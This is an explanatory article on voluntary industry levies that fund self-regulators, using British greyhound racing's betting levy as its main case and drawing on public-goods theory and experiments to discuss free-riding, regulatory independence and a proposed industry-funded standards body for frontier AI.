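# Voluntary industry levies that fund safety work by a self-regulator: free-riding, independence and frontier AI

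## What a voluntary industry levy is and how the money moves

A voluntary industry levy is a payment that firms in an industry make by a common formula, usually a share of turnover, without being legally required to. Some industries use one to fund safety or welfare work, and pass the money to a self-regulator, which is a body set up or run by the industry that makes and enforces rules for its firms. British greyhound racing has had such a levy since 1992. A bookmaker that takes £100m in greyhound bets in a year pays 0.6% of that, or £600,000, to the British Greyhound Racing Fund (BGRF). The BGRF, which collected £6.75m in 2024–25, makes grants for welfare work to the Greyhound Board of Great Britain (GBGB), the sport's regulator.

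Levies like this have two problems. Firms that pay nothing still get most of what the others pay for, and those that do pay may gain power over the body that is supposed to police them. How bad either problem gets depends a good deal on who controls each step as the money moves from the bookmaker to the regulator, so it helps to follow the £600,000 along that route.

### Five decisions inside one payment

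Somebody has to decide who pays, what quantity the rate applies to, who collects the money, how to spend it, and what the rules of the sport are. A different body can make each of these decisions.

In greyhound racing, bookmakers pay the levy, both betting shops and online firms. The rulebook of GBGB (2025) binds those the board licenses, such as trainers and tracks, and requires them to "have full regard to Greyhound welfare". A bookmaker therefore has less reason to want a soft regulator than a trainer would if trainers were paying. But Ladbrokes Coral, a large bookmaker, owned four tracks when Racing Post published *Ladbrokes Coral to pay voluntary greyhound levy on offshore turnover*, so the rules also applied to one of the payers.

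The levy base is the amount to which the rate applies. For most bookmakers it is turnover, meaning all the money staked before winnings are paid out. GBGB's *Licensed Greyhound Racing Continues to Make Strong Progress on Welfare* puts the levy at 0.6% of "profits", which contradicts the fund's own account and would produce a far smaller sum. If our bookmaker kept £15m of its £100m as profit, it would owe £90,000 instead of £600,000. Turnover is a poor base for a betting exchange, which matches customers who bet against each other and keeps only a commission. According to BGRF's *Making a contribution*, the fund works out what a normal bookmaker pays as a share of its gross gaming revenue (stakes minus winnings), and the exchange pays that share of its commission. Small shops that don't track greyhound bets separately can assume that greyhounds make up 12.8% of their turnover, according to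 BGRF's *Frequently asked questions*. A shop that takes £1m in bets of all kinds would then pay 0.6% of £128,000, or £768.

A levy fund, legally separate from the regulator, collects the money and passes it on. The BGRF collects every six months. It has no power to demand payment or inspect a bookmaker's accounts, and relies instead on audit certificates that the larger firms provide voluntarily.

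Each autumn the BGRF estimates its income for the coming year and asks GBGB to recommend a budget, which the fund's board settles in December. GBGB, the regulator, fills seven of the board's 14 seats, so it holds half the seats on the board that decides its own grant. Bookmakers, who provide the money, and their trade bodies fill six, and an independent chairman holds the last. Such a board can fund much besides safety. Amphlett, writing in the *Greyhound Star* in 2019, reported that welfare's share of the budget had risen from 41.4% to 51%, while prize money took another 23.5%. Prize money helps bookmakers by keeping races running for people to bet on, but it does little for injured dogs.

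GBGB, not the BGRF or the bookmakers, writes the Rules of Racing. The BGRF passes allegations of wrongdoing to GBGB for investigation.

British horse racing divides the same five decisions differently. Parliament has decided that bookmakers must pay, and a public body, the Horserace Betting Levy Board, collects and distributes the money. This is a statutory levy, which uses the same sort of formula but is compelled by law. GBGB wants one for greyhound racing too. Its *Petition launched to introduce a statutory levy on bookmakers to fund greyhound welfare* contrasts the present scheme, in which bookmakers pay "if they opt into the scheme", with one in which every betting company would pay a minimum percentage. Such a law would change who pays without necessarily changing who writes the rules.

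### Why firms that do not pay still benefit

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who haven't paid. Much safety work is a public good, or close to one. For example, if a levy funds a study of which racetrack surfaces cause fewer broken legs, the results are just as useful to a track whose bookmakers never contributed.

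Reputation works in a similar way, because customers and ministers tend to judge a trade as a whole. The BGRF appeals to this shared reputation when it asks non-payers to join, citing "continuing intense Government scrutiny of the betting sector". Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, described the same effect in his own industry. In remarks that appear in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he said people get very scared at any implication that some firms might not do the right thing. He also argued that transparent reporting of small accidents might help the industry avoid catastrophic ones. A firm that never has a serious accident can still suffer from a competitor's, since the rules that follow will probably apply to both. It also benefits when somebody else's safety spending prevents an accident.

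This creates a temptation to free-ride, which means benefiting from work that others pay for while paying nothing or too little. If our bookmaker stops paying, it saves the full £600,000. The fund loses about 9% of its income, most of the welfare work carries on, and the bookmaker still takes bets on the same races. In his *Chairman's message* of summer 2025, the fund's chairman, Joe Scanlon, complained of a minority of medium-sized companies that "benefit greatly" from the sport and ignore the moral argument for contributing. By his estimate, though, firms with around 96% of the betting-shop market do pay, which selfishness alone does not easily explain.

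Even when nearly every firm pays, an industry can spend too little if the agreed rate is low. GBGB argues that this has happened, and that 0.6% cannot secure the dogs' welfare in the long run. GBGB would receive the extra money, which is a reason for some caution about its view of the right rate.

### Independence in four parts

A regulator or researcher is independent to the extent that it can act against a payer's interest without losing money, posts or access. The opposite extreme is capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public. Neither is easy to observe directly, and scholars don't agree on how to define or measure independence, as Gilardi and Maggetti acknowledge in *The independence of regulatory authorities* (2010). But an outsider can check who controls the budget, the appointments, the agenda and publication. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence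 of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a study of the national bodies that audit governments, covers all four and extends its findings to regulators.

The important features of the budget are who sets it, for how long, and whether a payer can stop the money. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a survey of 48 public regulators in 26 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that 88% received their money a year at a time. It treated this as a risk because annual funding can give whoever sets the budget more opportunities for undue influence. The BGRF's budget is also annual. A voluntary levy adds an exit threat, which is a payer's ability to punish an unwelcome decision by stopping its payments.

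A regulator's independence also depends on whom it is supposed to be independent from. Gilardi's index of formal independence for regulators includes whether the budget comes from the government or from another source, such as fees on the regulated firms. The index measures independence from politicians, so industry money can raise a regulator's score, even though that same money is the problem for someone worried about capture by industry.

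Appointment rules determine who chooses the people in charge, how long they serve, and whether they need anyone's goodwill to stay on. Gilardi's index treats longer terms as a sign of independence. BGRF directors serve three years and then need their member organisation to nominate them again, which makes them something like delegates. That may suit a fund meant partly to let bookmakers and the sport bargain with each other, but it would suit a regulator's disciplinary panel much less.

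The agenda is the choice of what to inspect, test or study. A payer who has no power over a finding may still be able to prevent an inquiry from taking place. Payers usually get this control by earmarking their money. The BGRF, for example, gives GBGB money for certain budget items, and a regulator funded item by item has to find other money for an inquiry that isn't on the list.

Finally, the BGRF publishes its accounts on its website. It has them audited every year, though as a small company it has no legal duty to. Directors with an interest in a grant leave the room while the others consider it, and the fund publishes the grants concerned. This lets an outsider follow the money, but it doesn't show whether a regulator can publish a finding that embarrasses a payer. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, raises that question about outside evaluators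 of AI models. It proposes that companies may correct errors and point out security risks but may not control the conclusions, that an independent reviewer should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should record any redaction or serious disagreement. Readers can check an evaluator's compliance with such a rule against what it publishes.

A good score on all four does not guarantee independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of 16 European regulators that plotted formal independence against how independently each behaved towards politicians. The relationship was weakly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation. Sweden's financial regulator had high formal independence but behaved much less independently, while the reverse was true of Germany's. The comparison suggests that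 reading a body's constitution is not enough to judge its independence, though sixteen cases can't establish that formal rules are useless. OECD/IDI come to a similar view from surveys in which 58% of the main factors that audit institutions named as strengthening their independence were informal, such as trust and professional norms.

Part of the gap arises because money can affect a decision in two ways. A payer exerts influence when it telephones the regulator, votes down a grant or withholds a payment, and this tends to leave a trace in minutes or accounts. A regulator anticipates influence when it expects a bad reaction and adjusts beforehand, perhaps by dropping a case it would otherwise have opened, and this leaves no trace. Gilardi and Maggetti's definition of independence covers both, since it includes an agency's ability to form its own preferences as well as its ability to act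 on them.

In Racing Post's *GBGB chairman optimistic for year ahead*, GBGB's chairman, Philip Davies, described pressing bookmakers for more money and finding them "receptive to paying more". Nothing suggests that any bookmaker asked for a favour in return. But a regulator seeking money from bookmakers has a reason to think about how they will react to its next decision, and no minutes would show whether it did. An absence of recorded interference is therefore weak evidence of independence, since one would expect it from a timid regulator as well as a strong one.

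### From donation to taxation

A voluntary levy is one of several ways to pay for safety work, which differ in what a firm loses if it refuses. A firm that refuses to donate loses little or nothing, and a donor chooses the amount and can change it the next year. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary of the British government's autumn budget by the trade association techUK, lists up to £200m in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic for a national biosecurity initiative. Because this contribution is in kind, the recipient depends on the companies for access as well as for value.

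Under a voluntary levy, a formula rather than the donor sets the amount. A firm that refuses to pay loses some standing with its peers and may make legislation, which firms want to avoid, more likely. Economists speak of a legislative threat when government may impose a levy or rules if the voluntary scheme fails. Ministers can also press firms directly. A parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Greyhound Racing* (2020) records that the government had secured a new funding commitment for greyhound welfare from five of the largest online bookmakers. The payments remained voluntary in law, but the bookmakers are unlikely to have offered them unprompted.

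Some membership dues are closer to compulsory, because a firm must pay them to be in business at all. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private self-regulator, but a US brokerage firm generally has to belong to it to deal with the public. A statutory levy goes further by making non-payment unlawful. The one on horse-race betting was on course to raise £110m in the year to March 2026, according to Racing Post's *Levy yield projected to have hit post-reform high of £110m* (2026). The difference between this and the greyhound fund's £6.75m can't be credited to compulsion, since the two sports differ in size and the two levies use different formulas. General taxation goes furthest and removes the link between firm and regulator altogether. The same British budget gave £120m to the AI Security Institute, a government body, and an AI company that is unhappy with the institute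 cannot reduce that sum.

Moving a levy from donation towards taxation makes free-riding harder and weakens firms' threat to leave. It also gives politicians more power over the regulator, and they have their own reasons to underfund it. The source of the money doesn't settle who controls the regulator, since Parliament could compel every firm to pay and still let the industry pick the board.

Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now face this choice. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays an unverified report that the three hope to launch it by early 2027 without government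 oversight. The idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wrote that the funding would "likely mostly come from industry", according to CNA. The firms paying for the body would then also be the firms it regulates.

### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Economic theory can show what follows from assumptions about how firms and regulators behave, such as whether a self-interested firm would pay under a rule that nobody pays unless nine firms in ten do. It can't show that real firms behave as assumed. Experiments give better evidence of cause, because a researcher who assigns the rule at random can attribute the difference in payments to it. But the participants are often students playing for small sums, who may not decide as a company's board would.

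Statistical studies look at real firms with real money at stake, but those firms choose whether to join a voluntary scheme. If members turn out safer than non-members, the scheme may have made them safer, or they may have been safer before they joined.

The records of actual levies show what people agreed to, who paid and what happened when somebody stopped, but they are much weaker evidence of why. Scanlon's 96%, if his estimate is right, is evidence of who paid, not of their motives. The bookmakers behind it may care about the dogs, fear a statutory levy, or want to protect a product they sell every day, and the fund's accounts would look the same in each case. Interested parties also write most of these records. The fund has a reason to stress how many firms pay, while GBGB, which is campaigning for a statutory levy, has a reason to stress how little they pay.

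## Economic theory: when firms pay and when a paid regulator stays strict

Economists usually study free-riding with a model called the linear public-goods game. Each of n firms has some money, its endowment, and decides how much of it to put into a common fund, which spends the money on something that benefits them all. A firm's payoff is then:

endowment − its own contribution + m × the total that all firms contribute

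Here m is the benefit that each firm gets from one unit in the fund, no matter who paid it. The model covers values of m between 1/n and 1. If m were above 1, a firm would profit from paying even if no other firm did. If m were below 1/n, each unit paid would benefit the whole industry by less than one unit, so the firms would be better off if none of them paid.

Suppose there are five firms, m is 0.3, and a levy fund asks each firm for 1 unit. A firm that pays gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, a net loss of 0.7. The loss is the same however many of the others pay, so each firm does best by paying nothing. But each unit paid also brings 0.3 to each of the other four firms, so the industry gets 1.5 for every 1 it spends. The table shows each firm's gain or loss compared with having no levy.

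| Firms that pay | Each payer | Each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | – |

If all five firms pay, each gains 0.5, but a firm that stops paying while the other four continue gains 1.2. If every firm stops paying for this reason, each gains 0.

### Why a group of four can hold together

That reasoning assumes that the other firms will keep paying whatever happens. Suppose instead that the payers decide together whether to continue, and do so only if they gain. Four payers gain 0.2 each. If one leaves, the other three would lose 0.1 each by continuing, so they stop, and the firm that left gets 0 instead of 0.2. Each of the four is therefore better off staying. The fifth firm gets 1.2 without paying and would get only 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. A group of five isn't stable, because any one firm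 can leave knowing that the other four will still gain by continuing.

This test comes from the study of price cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) called a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. In their model, the cartel holds back output to raise the price. Outsiders get the high price and sell as much as they like, so they always earn more than members. They quote the economist George Stigler's observation that the promoter of a merger gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

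d'Aspremont and colleagues nonetheless proved that a stable cartel always exists if the firms are identical and finite in number. One can find it by starting with a single member and adding others until the next firm prefers to stay out. Members stay because a departure lowers the price for everyone, including the firm that left. If the industry consists of infinitely many tiny firms, no single departure affects the price, and no cartel is stable. In their worked example the stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

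In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) examined a similar question about treaties, which no third party can enforce. The model in his later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), includes the five-firm example as a special case. The size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost of paying divided by the benefit to each firm. In the example, that ratio is 1/0.3, or about 3.33, so the stable group has four firms. This result does not depend on the size of the industry. If there were fifty firms and each still got 0.3 from every unit, only four would pay.

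Barrett also found that voluntary agreements fall furthest short where they are most needed. If m were 0.6, the five firms could gain a total of 10 by all paying, but the stable group would shrink to two and the total gain would be 4. If m were only 0.22, all five would pay, but their total gain would be just 0.5. When firms value the safety work highly, a few payers are enough to make it worthwhile, and the rest can leave it to them.

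Barrett set out to prove the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 conjecture that only a small group can sustain full cooperation. He found that Olson was right, but that the limit on group size depends on the payoffs. The limit can be below three countries for one problem and at least 200 for another.

For a levy, much depends on whether each firm's benefit shrinks as the industry grows. If fifty firms shared the same 1.5 per unit, each would get 0.03 and the stable group would have 34 members. Each member would gain just 0.02, and would keep paying only if it believed that leaving would make the other 33 stop. That belief is plausible among four firms that know one another, but much less so among 34.

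### Participation thresholds and their weak point

A participation threshold is a rule that nobody pays unless a set number or share of firms agree to pay. If the five firms set the threshold at five, a firm that refuses gets 0, because the levy never starts, while a firm that agrees gets 0.5. Full payment is then an equilibrium, meaning no firm can gain by changing its own decision.

But suppose one firm refuses anyway. Under the rule, the other four keep their money and get nothing, but if they waived the rule and paid, they would gain 0.2 each. If the fifth firm expects them to do that, it will refuse and collect 1.2. So the threshold is credible only if the remaining firms would lose by paying without the last one. With five firms, this requires 4 × m to be no more than 1, so m can't exceed 0.25. At 0.22, four payers would lose 0.12 each and have no reason to waive the rule. In the original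 example, with m at 0.3, a threshold of four would be credible but five would not.

Firms have an advantage over countries because, as Barrett points out, a court can enforce a lawful contract between firms, so a firm that has signed up can't quietly stop paying. But this doesn't oblige the fifth firm to sign, or prevent the other four from making a new contract without it. Barrett adds that most treaties end up with more members than their participation clause requires, which he takes as a sign that such clauses mostly help countries coordinate and do little to deter free-riding.

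The fund could also offer something that only payers get. If payment earned a firm a safety badge worth 0.8 to it, paying 1 would return 1.1, and the firm would pay regardless of what the others did. But a badge is only worth that much if customers notice and believe it.

### Paying to avoid a law

Governments can make firms more willing to pay a voluntary levy by threatening to legislate. A firm should prefer the levy if it costs less than the expected cost of a law, which is the law's cost to the firm multiplied by its probability of passing. Suppose a law would cost each of the five firms 3 units, and has a 50% chance of passing if the voluntary scheme fails and none if it succeeds. The expected cost is then 1.5, so a levy of 1 is cheaper. If the chance is only 30%, the expected cost is 0.9 and the firm would rather risk the law.

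Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, studied bargaining over pollution under the threat of a law. They found that polluters generally agree to larger cuts when the law is more likely. They also found that free-riding can make an agreement among several firms less likely, because a firm that does nothing still escapes the law if the others do enough.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show how this can happen with two firms. A government wants the firms to cut their combined emissions from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions if they don't. Under the tax, each firm would earn $64. If they split the cut, each earns $96. If one firm makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other earns $100. Each firm would like the other to make the cut, but would rather make it alone than pay the tax. In equilibrium, therefore,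 one firm makes the whole cut, though the theory doesn't determine which one. With more firms, they prove that the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax.

The same logic applies to a levy. Suppose the government will hold off on legislating if the levy raises 5 units, no matter who pays. To isolate the effect of the threat, this example ignores the benefits of the safety work. The payers split the 5 units equally, and each agrees to pay as long as its share is no more than the expected cost of the law.

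| Chance of a law if the levy fails | Expected cost to each firm | Firms that pay | Each payer's share | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 0 | – | – |
| 40% | 1.2 | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2 | 2.50 | 3 |

A threat that is too weak raises no money. Once the threat is strong enough for the fund to meet its target, strengthening it further raises nothing extra, because the target is fixed, and leaves fewer firms carrying the whole burden. Segerson (2018), a review of this literature, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. The example supports them on the total raised, but a fund that meets its target may still have many free-riders.

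It is also possible that no firm pays, even when the threat is strong. A firm that expects no other firm to pay would have to provide all 5 units itself, which would cost it more than the law would. Dawson and Segerson think firms will probably avoid this outcome, since every firm does at least as well when a group forms, though somebody still has to organise the group.

The payers may eventually want the law themselves. In the 50% row, each of the four pays 1.25, so a statutory levy charging all five firms 1 would save each payer 0.25. But the threat of that particular law wouldn't persuade anyone to pay 1 voluntarily, because a legislative threat only works if the law would cost firms more than the voluntary scheme does.

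The discussion so far has treated the probability of a law as given. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) derives it from the choices of consumers, who must spend money to organise and lobby for stricter rules. Firms move first and can offer just enough voluntary improvement that a campaign is not worth its cost. For example, suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 6. If firms voluntarily provide improvements worth a little over 4, the law would add less than 6, so consumers don't campaign. If a campaign would cost more than 10, firms don't need to offer anything. If campaigning is very cheap, fighting the law may cost firms less than making enough improvements to prevent a campaign.

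Under certain assumptions about how lobbying works, Maxwell and colleagues conclude that this leaves consumers no worse off, because they save the cost of the campaign. That conclusion covers only those who could have campaigned, so it doesn't extend to greyhounds. They also found that firms that can't coordinate will forestall fewer laws, although a firm will still act when its own contribution determines whether a law is forestalled. They therefore favour a competition policy that lets firms agree on voluntary measures. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, is less optimistic. He found that if firms can lobby the legislature and can break a voluntary agreement, the agreement never reaches the best level for society, though it sometimes does better than the law that lobbying would have produced.

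### The assumptions that matter most

All these results depend on firms being able to see who has paid. Suppose one of the four payers in the first example secretly contributes 0.5 instead of 1. Its gain rises from 0.2 to 0.55, while each honest payer's gain falls to 0.05. If a second firm does the same, the two honest firms lose 0.1 each and would do better to stop paying.

The obvious remedy is an audit, but somebody has to pay for it. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that earlier theory had largely ignored the need to enforce voluntary schemes. In the five-firm example, an audit costing each payer 0.3 would turn the four payers' gain of 0.2 into a loss of 0.1. Yet this could bring in the fifth firm, because the levy would now be worth paying only if all five paid, and each would then gain 0.2. If the audit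 cost each payer 0.6, the levy would not be worth paying even if all five paid. The greyhound fund uses voluntary audit certificates, which are cheap but leave the fund less certain of what it is owed.

The government's threat must also be credible. Dawson and Segerson assume that firms are certain to be taxed if they miss the target, but few industries face such a definite threat. In the table above, the fund is paid in full when the chance of a law is 40% but receives nothing when it is 30%. A minister who rules out legislation could therefore end the funding without meaning to.

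The assumption that the firms are equal is probably the most misleading one, since few industries are like that. Olson argued that a large member of a group may get so much of the benefit that it will pay alone, while the small members free-ride. Suppose one of the five firms has 80% of the market and gets 80% of the benefit of safety work. Each unit in the fund is then worth 1.2 to it, so it gains by paying even if nobody else does, and no threshold or threat is needed to make it pay. If it supplies all 5 units, it makes a net gain of 1, and each of the four small firms gets 0.375 for nothing.

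That is good for the fund's income but bad for the regulator's independence, because a regulator that depends on one firm's money has a lot to lose by annoying it. The conditions that make free-riding least harmful can therefore make the firm's threat to leave more serious.

### Why a self-regulator goes easy on its members

A self-regulator may be too lenient even if nobody threatens its budget, because it acts for its members. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, analyse an organisation that polices fraud by its own members, as American stock exchanges have done with brokers. It chooses how likely it is to investigate a member and what penalties to impose. They show that it investigates less than customers would like. It does so because weak enforcement lets members charge more, not because they want to commit fraud.

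Suppose, as a simplified example, that a broker can steal 100 from a customer but loses both the 100 and its fee if it is investigated. It will stay honest if its fee is at least as large as what it could expect to make by stealing. If there is an 80% chance of an investigation, a fee of 25 is enough, because stealing would give the broker a 20% chance of keeping 125, which is also worth 25 on average. If the chance is 50%, the fee has to be 100. Nobody steals in either case, but customers pay four times as much for an honest broker in the second. Brokers can't compete by undercutting this fee, because customers would have good reason not to trust a cheaper one, so the self-regulator has in effect given its members a monopolist's power over price.

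Government oversight changes this. Suppose that if the self-regulator investigates fewer than 70% of cases, the government will take over and investigate 70% itself. The self-regulator then has a reason to investigate 70% to keep control, and the fee falls to about 43. This threat can work even if the government's investigators are slower and more expensive, since they may never have to investigate anybody. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tests the theory in an experiment and supports it. The paper describes the predicted effect as largely offsetting the members' market power. But the self-regulator has no reason to be stricter than the government would be, so it will be lax if the government is known to be lax.

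In a later paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (2007), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty considered customers who can also punish a firm they suspect of cheating by taking their business elsewhere. They found that a self-regulator's investigations can displace this punishment in a way that benefits its members and leaves customers worse off than they would be with no self-regulator.

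These papers are about customers whom a firm might cheat, but an unsafe product often harms people who never bought it and can't offer the firm a higher fee to be careful. A self-regulator that serves its members gives these people's interests even less weight than customers' interests. The theory applies less directly to greyhound racing, where most of the payers aren't the ones being regulated, though a bookmaker might still oppose strict regulation that meant fewer races to bet on.

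### What a payer with 40% of the budget can do

A payer can influence even a regulator that wants to be strict, and can do so without saying anything. Suppose one firm supplies £4m of a regulator's £10m budget, and the regulator is considering investigating that firm. It values the investigation as much as £1.2m of other work, and the investigation would cost £0.2m, so the net benefit is £1m. If the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the firm will stop paying in response, its expected loss is £0.8m and it goes ahead. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the expected loss is £1.2m and it drops the idea. The expected loss equals the net benefit at 25%.

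A smaller payer has much less power. A firm that supplied 9% of the budget, or £0.9m, couldn't deter this investigation even if it were certain to leave. But one departure may set off others, as it did in the group of four. If there is an even chance that the remaining £6m would go too, the large payer's departure would cost the regulator £7m on average, and a 15% chance of that departure is enough to make the regulator back down.

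The firm might not carry out its threat to leave. Suppose that leaving would raise the chance of a law by 50 percentage points, and that the law would cost the firm £10m. Leaving would then save it £4m but carry an expected loss of £5m, so the regulator can ignore the threat. The risk of a law gives the firm a reason to keep paying as well as a reason to start. But if leaving would also end the regulator's power to investigate the firm, and the firm expects the investigation to cost it £2m, it would save £6m. That is more than the expected loss, so it has good reason to leave.

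Compulsory payment removes this part of the firm's influence. The regulator receives the £4m whatever it decides, so the expected loss is zero and the investigation goes ahead. But the firm keeps any seats it has on the regulator's board. Suppose the board has five members who decide by majority, and each is as likely to oppose the investigation as to support it. The chance that they block it is 50%. If the firm fills two seats and those members always vote to block, it needs only one of the other three votes, and the chance rises to 87.5%.

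The firm also still has its expertise. It may hold the records that the regulator needs and employ most of the people who understand them. If its refusal to help raised the cost of the investigation from £0.2m to £1.5m, the regulator would drop the case, even with its income safe, because it thinks the investigation is worth only £1.2m. To prevent that, the regulator would need its own staff who can read the records and a legal right to obtain them.

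## Laboratory and field experiments on contributing and on paying inspectors

The theory predicts that a self-interested firm will pay nothing into a common fund unless its payment affects what the others do. Economists have run the public-goods game with people, usually students, who pay into a common pot over repeated rounds and keep what they earn.

*Public Goods*, Ledyard's 1995 survey of experiments on contributing to a shared pot, found that players typically contribute 40% to 60% of their money in the first round, far more than a selfish player would give but far less than would earn the group the most. Contributions then fall as the game is repeated. They fell steeply in one version of an experiment that Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl ran in Amsterdam, reported in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Four players each had 20 points per round, and every point put in the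 pot paid 0.4 points to each of them. The average contribution fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the twentieth. When each point paid 0.65 instead, players still gave an average of 7.1 points in the last round.

Researchers disagree about why contributions fall. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, argue that many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give slightly less. If everybody gives 90% of what the group gave in the previous round, an average of 10 points falls to about 3.9 by the tenth round, even though nobody set out to free-ride. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, analysed 237 of these games and instead favour the explanation that players start out confused and gradually learn that keeping their money earns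 them more.

If Burton-Chellew and West are right, the high early contributions are largely mistakes, and a company with a finance department is unlikely to make them. If Fischbacher and Gächter are right, firms that pay slightly less than their share are a risk to a levy fund, because others may copy them. In either case, high receipts in the first year are weak evidence that a voluntary levy will last.

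### Punishing free-riders

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players punish each other. Players in groups of four had 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each player. They played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten rounds in which, after seeing what the others had given, they could spend their own money to reduce another player's earnings. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth. A selfish player would never buy one, since it costs money and brings nothing back.

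Players paid to punish others anyway, and they punished the lowest contributors most heavily. In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged about 85% of the endowment with punishment and 38% without it. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, contributions averaged about 58% with punishment and 19% without it. The reshuffled groups are informative because players who punished a free-rider there were unlikely to benefit if that person later gave more.

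Firms can also punish a non-payer, for example by criticising it in public or refusing to work with it, but they have less freedom to do so than the students did. An agreement among competitors to boycott another firm may break competition law, and a bookmaker can't take away a tenth of a rival's profits at will. Punishment also requires firms to know who gave what, which is difficult when a levy fund can't inspect accounts.

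### Joining a body that only some will join

An industry that sets up a self-regulator usually leaves punishment to that body, which can only punish firms that have joined. Kosfeld and colleagues designed their main experiment around this problem. The same four people played together for 20 rounds. In each round, they said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to contribute all 20 of their points. Those who were willing then saw how many others were, and voted on whether to form the organisation, which required a unanimous vote. It cost its members 2 points in total, and anyone who had stayed out could contribute any amount.

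The table shows what each player would earn if outsiders gave nothing, and how often the organisation went ahead. A player earns 20 points if nobody contributes.

| Return per point | Players willing to join | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | How often they went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
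| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

If players cared only about their own earnings, the stable organisation would have three members at the lower return and two at the higher one. At the lower return, exactly three players were willing to join in 65 rounds, and they turned the organisation down in 50 of them. Each gave up 3.3 points rather than let the fourth player earn 44. At the higher return, groups of three turned down the organisation in 37 of 59 rounds, even though it would have nearly doubled their earnings. Of the organisations that did form, 83% at the lower return and 68% at the higher one included all four players.

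The weak point of participation thresholds is that the remaining firms may waive the rule and pay anyway. Kosfeld's players had no threshold to waive, yet they often behaved as though they had a strict one. This helped to bring in the fourth player in some groups but left others without an organisation. At the lower return, players formed an organisation in only 43% of rounds. At the higher return, players who tried and failed to form one contributed an average of 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the chance. The difference is only marginally significant, but it suggests that a failed attempt to set up a levy could leave an industry worse off than no attempt.

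Overall, being able to form an organisation still raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return, they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to fairness. People dislike paying while somebody else free-rides, and will give up some money to prevent it. The votes could also be strategic. A player who votes against a group of three loses 3.3 points now, but if the refusal persuades the fourth player to join next time, that player gains 8.2 points in every later round. Both motives would produce the same votes, and both could be present in a group that stays together for 20 rounds.

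The unanimity rule also makes players look more hostile to partial membership than they probably were. At the lower return, all three players voted yes 23% of the time, the rate expected if each had voted independently with a 61% chance of saying yes. So most individual votes may well have been in favour. A levy doesn't normally need unanimity, and willing firms can go ahead without one that objects. That may be partly why most of the betting-shop market pays the greyhound levy even though some firms refuse.

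But firms have a reason to mind free-riders that the students didn't. A student who earned 23.3 points was no worse off for somebody else earning 44, whereas a firm that pays a levy may lose customers to a competitor that spends the same money on lower prices. This may not matter much for a levy as small as 0.6% of turnover, though it would matter more to a firm with thin margins. It would also matter more if the self-regulator's rules were expensive to follow, because a competitor outside the scheme could avoid those too.

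### Thresholds and refunds

In another group of experiments, the pot pays out only if total contributions reach a set target. Players may hold back because their money may be wasted if the target isn't reached, or because the others may reach it without their help. Refunding contributions when the target is missed removes the first reason but not the second.

Suppose five firms need to raise 50 units for a safety laboratory that would be worth 20 to each of them, and each is asked for 10. Without a refund, a firm that pays gains 10 if the other four also pay and loses 10 if they don't, so it should pay only if it thinks the chance that they will is better than even. With a refund, it loses nothing if the plan fails, so it should pay even if that chance is low. But if it expects the other firms to raise the full 50 by themselves, it can benefit without paying, and a refund doesn't change that.

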